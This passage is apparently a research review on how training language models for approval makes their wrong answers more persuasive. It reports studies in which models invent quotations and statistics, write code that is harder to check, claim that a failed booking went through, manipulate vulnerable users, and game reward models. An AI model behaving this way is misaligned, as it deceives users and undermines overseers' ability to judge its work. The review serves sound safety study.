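| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Humans | 61–66% | 78% | 89–94% | 33–38% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo | over 90% | 54% | over 94% | over 86% |

Before training, the sceptical judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment rejected almost half of the right answers, so it could come to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Khan and colleagues' judge already accepted nearly every right answer from the strongest consultants, so almost any further gain had to come from wrong ones. This difference in starting point is enough to explain why accuracy fell in Khan and colleagues' experiment but held steady in Arnesen and colleagues'. It also implies that accuracy would eventually have fallen there too if training had kept raising the win rate.

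Other differences may have contributed. An 8-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to find the deceptive strategies available to GPT-4-Turbo. The judge in this experiment asked no questions, and the consultants made only two speeches. Separating these explanations would require testing the same consultants with both an agreeable and a sceptical judge.

The trained consultant's speeches suggest that it learned habits suited to its particular judge. It used about 70% fewer quotations than before training, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words as before. When Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, assess the same models, its results had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for the debaters, but only 0.51 for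 the consultants.

It is therefore uncertain whether people would have accepted more of the trained consultant's wrong answers. Training against human raters, by contrast, would favour whatever habits persuade people.

### How much the reply matters

Arnesen and colleagues also tested which feature of debate helps the judge, by showing it the consultants' speeches in different ways:

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
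|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage came from having a case for each answer, even though the consultants never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, where nobody could reply, were also as accurate as debates with two speeches per side.

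The lack of a case for a competing answer therefore did more to make wrong rationales persuasive in this experiment than the lack of a rebuttal. Presenting a case for each answer is easier than arranging a real debate, since a developer can ask one model to write the best case for each side. But this requires knowing the competing answers, and a person reading a long report or a piece of code often doesn't know them.

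### Other tasks, and consultants who choose their answer

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, examined whether the results for debate extend beyond stories, using nine tasks and only model judges. They compared stronger and weaker debaters but not consultants, so they did not test whether better consultants make judges less accurate.

They rated five debaters from the opening arguments alone, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with the debater's skill, but here the trend was slight in the reading tasks and unclear in the tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, mainly in the reading tasks. Best-of-4 raised the ratings but did not significantly change the judge's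 accuracy.

A judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters say, which may be why their strength mattered less. The debating model also chose the most persuasive draft itself, whereas Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score the drafts for its own approval and then act as the judge. So the improvement in debate is best supported for questions about texts the judge cannot see. Arnesen and colleagues note that even there the trend is ambiguous among the strongest, GPT-4-level debaters.

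Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer. They kept only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The consultant was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions with shared information and 71% of the questions with images.

This setup is closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation similar to consultancy.

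Judges did about as well in open consultancy as with assigned answers when the consultant defended a right answer, but worse when it defended a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models make their own mistakes on harder questions, while researchers assign wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. If so, consultancy with assigned answers understates F for the mistakes models actually make.

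In their summary, the judge was equally convinced whether or not the consultant had chosen correctly. Taken literally, this means T equals F and approval does not indicate whether an answer is correct. If 16% of a consultant's answers are wrong, 16% of the answers the judge approves are wrong too, and a developer who trains on the approved answers reinforces the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. In open debate, where a second model argued against the first one's choice, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

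### Stronger advocates since 2024

More recent experiments use much stronger models, but those with human participants mostly compare protocols. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants but only one advocate, Claude Opus 4.5, so their results cannot show how F changes with the advocate's strength. In their sessions with model judges, consultancy made the judge less accurate than it was alone, a harm that the story task could hardly reveal. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84% of the questions correctly without help and 77% after consultancy with the stronger model, a statistically significant drop. Its accuracy also fell by about 6 points after debate, but that drop could be due to chance.

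In the story experiments, the judge started out guessing, so a consultant could not lower its accuracy much. But a consultant can persuade a judge with knowledge of its own to abandon a correct answer. Debate did not reliably prevent this. GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading debates, but the accuracy of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests optimisation directly, using full reinforcement learning instead of selection. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge replaces human raters. The researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the model trained alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, and its performance on the task got worse. When a critic argued against it during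 training, the judge remained reliable and the model reached a higher peak accuracy.

Making the judge weaker still led the model to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate could compensate.

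## Training on human approval and its effect on wrong answers

In the consultancy experiments, researchers mostly assigned the answer that a model had to defend. Wen and colleagues tested whether F also rises under RLHF, where the model chooses its own answer. They trained two small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The models got hardly any better at their tasks, but judges accepted many more of their wrong answers.

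Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended sophistry because nobody asked the models to mislead. They contrast it with earlier studies in which researchers prompted a model to deceive people, trained it on harmful examples, or gave it a deliberately exploitable reward. Critics have since argued that the experiment resembles those studies more than Wen and colleagues acknowledged.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

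The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. In each, the researchers measured correctness, human judgement and the training reward separately.

| | Reading (QuALITY) | Programming (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The chosen answer matches the answer key | The program passes every test in the dataset, 34 on average |
| Human judgement | A verdict within 3 minutes, with the story at hand | A verdict within 10 minutes, with the option of running the program |
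| Training reward | The score from one of two reward models | 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests, otherwise 0 |

In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for its choice. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), which is too long to read closely in three minutes. The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and fine-tuned it to imitate answers and arguments from the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The experts in that experiment wrote to persuade a judge, so the model had already been trained on arguments meant to persuade before RLHF began.

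The researchers then trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that repeatedly samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They did this with two reward models. For the task-specific one, they used about 8,500 human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about QuALITY stories. For the general one, they used about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

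For programming, they started from DeepSeek-Coder, which also has 7 billion parameters. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on raters' habits instead. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Human verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The correlation between two people's verdicts was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

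For the final judgements in the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with every argument, so the measured F is probably lower than it would be for unscreened raters. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model had produced an output, and never judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance.

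### Counting only the errors both models made

Wen and colleagues calculated F only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a rise in F could not come from the model missing different questions after training.

With this restriction, only the argument differs between the two answers compared in the reading task. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that is wrong before and after training has defended the same wrong answer both times. In the programming task, two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs, so a higher F may mean that the bugs are harder to find, even if the code looks no better. The programming task also has no written argument, so it tests how convincing wrong answers are, but not rationales in the usual sense.

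Each comparison used 250 questions. To get enough shared errors, the researchers chose 100 that both models got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. F is therefore based on about 100 questions per comparison. The researchers reweighted the whole sample to estimate overall approval and error rates.

### More approval, nearly all of it for wrong answers

| Training reward | F before | F after | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Change in approval (points) |
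|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. With the task-specific reward, the judges' error rate ended above 50%, worse than random guessing, even though they had the story in front of them when they read the model's argument.

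The table also shows where the extra approval went. Approving one more wrong output adds to both approval and errors, while approving one more right output adds to approval and removes an error. If correctness stays the same, and ΔA and ΔE are the changes in approval and in the error rate, then

extra wrong outputs approved = (ΔA + ΔE) / 2

extra right outputs approved = (ΔA − ΔE) / 2.

With the task-specific reward, judges approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward, they approved 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one, and in programming they approved 14 more wrong programs and no more right ones.

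The reading judges here could have accepted many more right answers, unlike the model judge that faced Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants. About half of the answers were right, so the error rates imply that judges accepted only about 55% to 65% of right answers before training. If training had made the model more persuasive in general, that share should have risen noticeably, but it did not.

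### Checks on the judges and the algorithm

Careless judging does not explain the result, because reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. Error rates rose for most judges: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. All three increases were statistically significant, though only barely in programming (p = 0.049).

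Judges also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, more of them labelled wrong answers as right with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know how easily they can miss a bug. The pay scheme deliberately discouraged answers of 50%, so these confidence levels are not true probabilities.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, to test whether PPO raises F regardless of the reward. People judged the results on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, human approval rose slightly or even fell, and F increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, since nothing had rewarded the model for explaining well, and judges often answered that they were unsure. In programming, judges became more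 confident and better calibrated. So PPO alone does not make wrong answers convincing, and the effect depends on what the reward measures.

### How the wrong answers changed

In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions became more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' income. After training, it gave what looked like quotations, with a named study and sums in the billions. The researchers describe these as fabricated. The judge accepted the wrong answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

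In the earlier story experiments, software would have shown the judge if a quotation was false. Here the judge had to search the story for the quotation within three minutes. Even finding it would not always have helped, because the trained model sometimes chose real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. When asked whether the Belphins in one story were robots or an alien race, the model collected phrases about them coming from beyond the stars. The judge accepted these as the evidence needed, though the Belphins are robots.

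The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it usually defended the same answer throughout. Its faulty inferences about cause and effect were also harder to spot.

Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a judge tried. This happened even when the trained model's program was worse. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 27% of the dataset's tests and the initial model's passed 58%, but the judge found the mistake in the initial model's program and accepted the trained model's.

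Part of the reason was readability. The initial model had divided its program into separate functions, so the judge could see which one was faulty. The trained model's program had tangled loops and conditions, so the judge had to rely on tests. In general, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex code after training. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

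Training did not use the judges' tests, but it rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests. Because the reward was close to what the judges would later check, it is not surprising that the programs did well with the judges.

Wen and colleagues also tried to find the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe scored 99.3% at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when it received a certain cue, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On the RLHF model, a similar probe did little better than guessing. A possible reason is that the deliberately trained model switches between two ways of working, which a probe can detect, while a model that is simply mistaken may have no internal sign of its mistake.

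### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) trace much of the effect to faults in the training code. They reran the reading task with the general reward and, as in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original researchers had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

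The cause was probably missing information. The code gave Llama 2 only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length, although the model can handle 4,096. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged that about 89% of the training examples and 86% of the validation examples did not. As a check on GPT-4o, they had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

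The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story, so it could judge little except how plausible the argument sounded. The model in training could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so almost the only way to raise the reward was to make a guess sound better.

A model that always answers B is right about half the time, and it argues for an answer that it did not get from the story, like a consultant with an assigned answer. If the outputs that people judged came from models with this habit, the reading results are less informative about ordinary RLHF and more informative about what happens when training makes a consultant more persuasive.

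Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions neither restriction. A table in its appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without a story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the restriction from the table.

The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. The critics would still be surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect in programming.

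### Training again with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task, this time giving the full story to both the model in training and the reward model. They also gave the reward model more detailed instructions. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can handle 128,000 tokens, and asked the model to reason before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The original model had stated its answer first and then defended it.

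Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training curves start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer.

Because the model and the prompts had changed along with the stories, the critics ran an ablation, a test that removes one change at a time. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but went back to giving the model shortened stories and the reward model no story.

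| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, answer first | Shortened for the model, absent for the reward model | about 50% | Yes |
| All changes | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Complete for both | 72% | No |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Shortened for the model, absent for the reward model | close to chance | No |

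Access to the full story clearly determined whether the model learned to answer correctly or learned almost nothing. But the ablation does not fit the critics' claim that missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, their term for reward rising while accuracy falls. Reward hacking did not reappear when the information was withheld again, so the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove it. Chandna and colleagues did not test which, but they reply that either explanation would show that the original result is fragile, since it would depend on one older model or one style of prompt. That is a fair objection, but it is separate from their claim about missing information.

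Their definition of reward hacking is also too narrow to show what happens to F. It excludes a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises, even though that model's wrong answers could have become much more convincing.

No people judged these new outputs. The critics did not repeat the programming runs or the training with the task-specific reward. Each run on full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their budget allowed only one run at a time. For programming, they measured how much text the code cut off and confirmed the accuracy of the starting model.

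### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement included in the forum version of the critique (December 2025). On intent, they describe their experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study the consequences. They chose the flaws in the reward but say they did not intend the models to deceive people. They had not prompted for deception, trained on examples of it or explicitly rewarded it. They also argue that the effect on people counts as unintended because the flaws in the reward models were different enough from the weaknesses of human judges. They accept that intent is a matter of degree.

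They defend the shortened stories by pointing out that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They concede that the leading laboratories may afford to train on long texts, but think that many other companies could still have the problem. They say that withholding the story from raters represents a realistic situation in which raters have too little time to check a long article. Judges in the earlier story experiments did not have the text either.

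The comparison with those experiments is not very strong. As Chandna and colleagues note, those judges had help, including verified quotations and, in debate, an opposing expert. The reward model had no such help, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one.

The point about limited time has better support. The reading judges had the whole story and still got more than 40% of their verdicts wrong before any RLHF. A reward model that copied those verdicts perfectly would have been wrong just as often, even with access to the story.

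The talk of a model organism is harder to reconcile with the original paper, where Wen and colleagues presented their pipeline as standard and distinguished it from work with "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". Readers had good reason to take the results as evidence about RLHF as developers normally practise it.

### What the experiment still supports

A fault in the training code affects how the trained model came to write as it did, but it does not invalidate the measurements of F, which record how people judged the answers. They saw wrong answers to the same questions without knowing which model had written them, and their acceptance rate was 18 to 24 percentage points higher for answers written after training. With about 100 questions per comparison, chance alone would rarely produce gaps of that size.

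The explanation for the rise has to be narrower. In the reading task, training on approval made wrong answers more convincing when the model mostly could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it. The same algorithm raised F much less in models rewarded for correctness, which supports this explanation. If those models also worked from shortened stories, some right answers could still be found, perhaps through hints in the wording of the options, and the imperfect rewards failed to encourage them.

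The reading task does not show that RLHF has this effect when the model can learn to answer correctly. The rerun suggests that training improves accuracy when improvement is possible. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were, so the rerun cannot show what happened to F.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing measurement matters. It assumes that the F measured on shared errors holds for all errors. Before training, the original model with the general reward was wrong on about 48 questions in 100, and with F at 46.7%, judges would have accepted about 22 of those errors. After training, it was wrong on about 50, and with F at 70.2%, they would have accepted 35. For the rerun's 28 errors to produce more than 22 acceptances, F would have to exceed roughly 80%. So users of the better-trained model would probably accept fewer errors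 in total, even if each remaining error were considerably harder to catch.

The rerun also does not show what would happen if training continued, because it stopped while accuracy was well short of 100%. Once a model has learned most of what it can about the right answers, more persuasive writing may again be the easiest way to gain approval.

The programming result has held up better. Most of the problem descriptions reached the model intact, and tests can show whether a program works, so correct answers were easier to reach. But the researchers chose a reward that checks only two easy cases, as little as a hurried rater would check, so the result applies less to developers who test code thoroughly.

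*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. It compared evaluators' ratings and several kinds of misleading wording before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a test about political topics, vague qualifications increased by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and both unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) by about 4%. These figures do not include F, so they do not show whether people accepted more false claims as a result.

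### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead. They say feedback from a product's own users has already caused this problem in practice, but they distinguish such feedback from ratings by paid annotators, which the experiment was meant to imitate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one case in which user feedback played a part. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made the model noticeably more eager to please, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

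Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped show how such feedback can produce false statements. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one task, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a poor rating when the model admitted it. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

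Here the model had the relevant fact and only the user lacked it, unlike in the reading task, where the model often could not determine the answer. Giving the model more context would not have removed the incentive. A rating collected after the user arrived at the airport might have, but the training used only ratings given during the conversation.

Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving other users suitable advice. Averaging results over all users could easily hide this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training, and sometimes better.

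The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a hidden space to reason before replying. Some of this reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often it justified whatever behaviour the training had rewarded, even though the training had not included any such reasoning. Someone who checked a model's conduct by reading this reasoning could therefore have found a plausible defence of that conduct.

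The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback was unrealistic in places. In one task, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the model highly. The experiments show what a model can learn from such flawed feedback, but they do not measure how often real users would believe the false statements.

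## Maths solvers rewarded for convincing wrong solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for writing wrong maths solutions that a much smaller model accepted as right. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, did not ask their models for wrong answers.

Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to improve legibility, meaning how easily a person can check a solution, and they used the wrong solutions to train the smaller model. But the experiment also tests whether wrong solutions that convince a model judge convince people too. In their abstract, they report that people became less accurate at judging these solutions as training went on. The evidence is a small pilot study, which they describe in an appendix as potentially flawed.

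### The training game

The game uses two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the solver (the "prover" in the paper), writes out a solution and gives an answer. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be right. In the main experiment, the solver's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, which the researchers enlarged with 100,000 generated ones. They used half of the training problems for the verifier and the other half for the solver. Each round had the same order:

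1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all of these solutions come from the solver before any training in the game.
2. The solver trains against this verifier. Its prompt puts it in one of two roles at random. The "helpful" role calls for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" role calls for wrong solutions that it accepts.
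3. The researchers mix the new solutions into the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

The verifier gives each solution a score, V. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and training raises σ(V_right − V_wrong), the probability it assigns to the right one. The solver's reward depends on V′, which is V minus the average score of all the solver's attempts at that problem in the same role, including the current one.

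| | Right when helpful, or wrong when sneaky | Wrong when helpful, or right when sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average (V′ > 0) | V′ | −V′ |
| Average or less convincing | −1 | −1 |

The flat penalty of −1 makes convincing the verifier more important than playing the assigned role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that made the role more important, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning what makes a solution correct.

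### From obvious mistakes to subtle ones

In later rounds, the solver needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. The researchers also trained separate solvers purely to attack the verifier. When the verifier had a hundredth of the solver's computation, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round.

The early wrong solutions would fool few people. In one problem, John takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long. The verifier gave a high score to a first-round solution that adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

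A solution from a later round works out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It adds up the rooms correctly, rounds up to whole gallons and splits the bill between two people. The only mistake is in the division, which gives 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the pair buy four gallons when they need three. Another solution from the same round makes a more obvious mistake, treating November as having 11 days.

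Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each wrong solution. The worst portion still scored very low in later rounds, but the average score rose, so the mistakes had become more isolated.

The solver started afresh each time, so these changes came from the tougher verifier, not from skill it had built up. A solver can fool a weak verifier with nonsense that a person would reject at once. It doesn't have to find mistakes that a person might also miss until the verifier catches the obvious ones.

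### Two tests with people

The researchers ran two studies in which people judged solutions under a time limit. Only the pilot included solutions from the sneaky role.

| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 | 75, of whom 4 were excluded |
| Time per solution | 1 minute | 45 seconds |
| Solvers tested | Sneaky, and one rewarded only for convincing the verifier, among others | Starting solver, helpful, and one rewarded only for right answers |
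| Order | Earlier rounds first, over about a month | Random assignment |

In the pilot, judges' accuracy on the sneaky solutions was fairly high but fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues give the accuracies only in a chart. Since the sneaky role called for wrong solutions, lower accuracy means a higher F.

This is hard to interpret because judges saw the later solutions towards the end of the month, when they may have been tired and quicker to accept anything. Practice would have had the opposite effect and could have hidden part of the rise in F. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, but they cannot separate either from the effect of training.

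The same judges also saw solutions from a solver that had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. Their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This does not rule out fatigue or a rise in F, because judges who accept more solutions of both kinds do worse on wrong ones but better on right ones, and the two effects can offset each other. All of these solutions came from solvers that had finished a round of training, so they cannot be used to compare training with no training.

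Training solvers against a model verifier therefore probably made their wrong solutions harder for people to reject. The examples, GPT-4's ratings and the pilot all support this, but the only direct evidence comes from ten people. The main study could have been a much better test if it had included the sneaky solutions.

### Training for right answers alone

The main study collected 15,983 judgements. Judges had to decide whether the whole solution was valid. They had no calculator or scratch paper and worked for at most four hours in total. Each judge saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each solver.

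One of these solvers was rewarded only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Judges became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the solver could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, judges made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

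These errors do not measure how much F changed, because a muddled solution could make a hurried judge reject a right answer or accept a wrong one.

With the helpful solver, judges became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they were as good at judging its solutions as the starting solver's, and it solved many more problems. But OpenAI says it improved only half as much as a solver trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the one trained only for right answers.

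Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn a hard-to-read solution into a clear one, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. They used small models, with Llama 2 as solver and translator, and did not test the results on people.

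A translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of Kim and Lee's game, it then gets a higher reward for convincing the verifier that the wrong answer is correct, as a sneaky solver does. Their actual training reward only partly removes this incentive. It penalises a translation of a wrong answer for being more convincing than average, but even more for being less convincing.

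### Legibility in newer models

Later studies with stronger models have mostly measured legibility without training models to deceive. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's rationale helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. They divided answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the rationale. They then averaged the judge's accuracy with the rationale over the four groups, so that a judge could not score well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

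Across seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, the most accurate ones tended to score among the lowest on this measure, and the difference was concentrated in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, through its post-training on GSM8K. One group was wrong answers that model judges had accepted without a rationale. F for this group, the share the judges still accepted after reading the rationale, rose from 28.3% before the model's preference training to 39.8% after it.

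Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the wrong rationales more fluent, which removed clues to the errors. But F would also rise if the model had stopped making its easier mistakes. Grouping answers by the judges' first verdict only roughly controls for difficulty.

All of these comparisons used model judges, so as a check the researchers had 19 students judge answers to competition-style maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the rationale. With about 150 judgements in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference, but there is no sign that the rationales helped.

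In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) from 12 open models. They gave weaker models part of a trace and measured how often those models could then finish the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking first for usefulness and near the top for accuracy. The study used only traces that led to right answers, so it shows how well a reader can follow good reasoning, not how persuasive wrong reasoning is.

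In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding a solver only for right answers places no limit on how far its wording can drift from human language, whereas training it on fixed examples does. They then trained three small models on GSM8K using each method. Other models read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. Llama's and Gemma's solutions were harder to follow after training for right answers than after training on examples, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

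Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to find new ways to reach an answer. If so, legibility is most at risk on problems that are new to a model. They also prove that limiting the drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, which resembles the legibility tax. But they have not tested this, and their proof does not establish how large the loss would be in practice.

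### Easy problems with known answers

Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to decide which solutions to reward in each role. Grade-school maths provides one, and its solutions follow fairly standard patterns. Most adults could solve such problems with enough time, so the judges were limited mainly by how long they had. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that legibility falls as problems get harder, but note that nobody had confirmed this. They assembled solutions with expert-marked errors in medicine, science, coding and other fields so that researchers could test it.

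These annotations would also add information missing from the original experiment, whose judges only clicked "true" or "false". A judge who rejected a wrong solution may have objected to a step that was correct. Such a rejection still counts as a success in F, but it would do little to help the judge catch the same mistake in a cleaner solution.

How easily people spot an error also depends on how the solution is presented. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked GSM8K solutions, most of which contained planted errors. They detected 73.5% of errors in plain text and 85.6% when the same reasoning appeared as an interactive diagram. F therefore depends partly on the display, and a better display might offset some of the effect of more subtle mistakes.

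The sneaky role shows what a model can learn when developers both ask for wrong solutions and reward them, but not how often ordinary training would produce such solutions. Developers can also use the role to train critics to find errors, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested. *SPC* (2025) describes a system in which one model replaces a step in a correct solution with a wrong one, and another model learns to detect it. To confirm that the new step is harmful, the system has a model finish the solution many times from the new step and from the original. The new step counts as wrong if no attempt from it succeeds and at least 75% of attempts from the original do.

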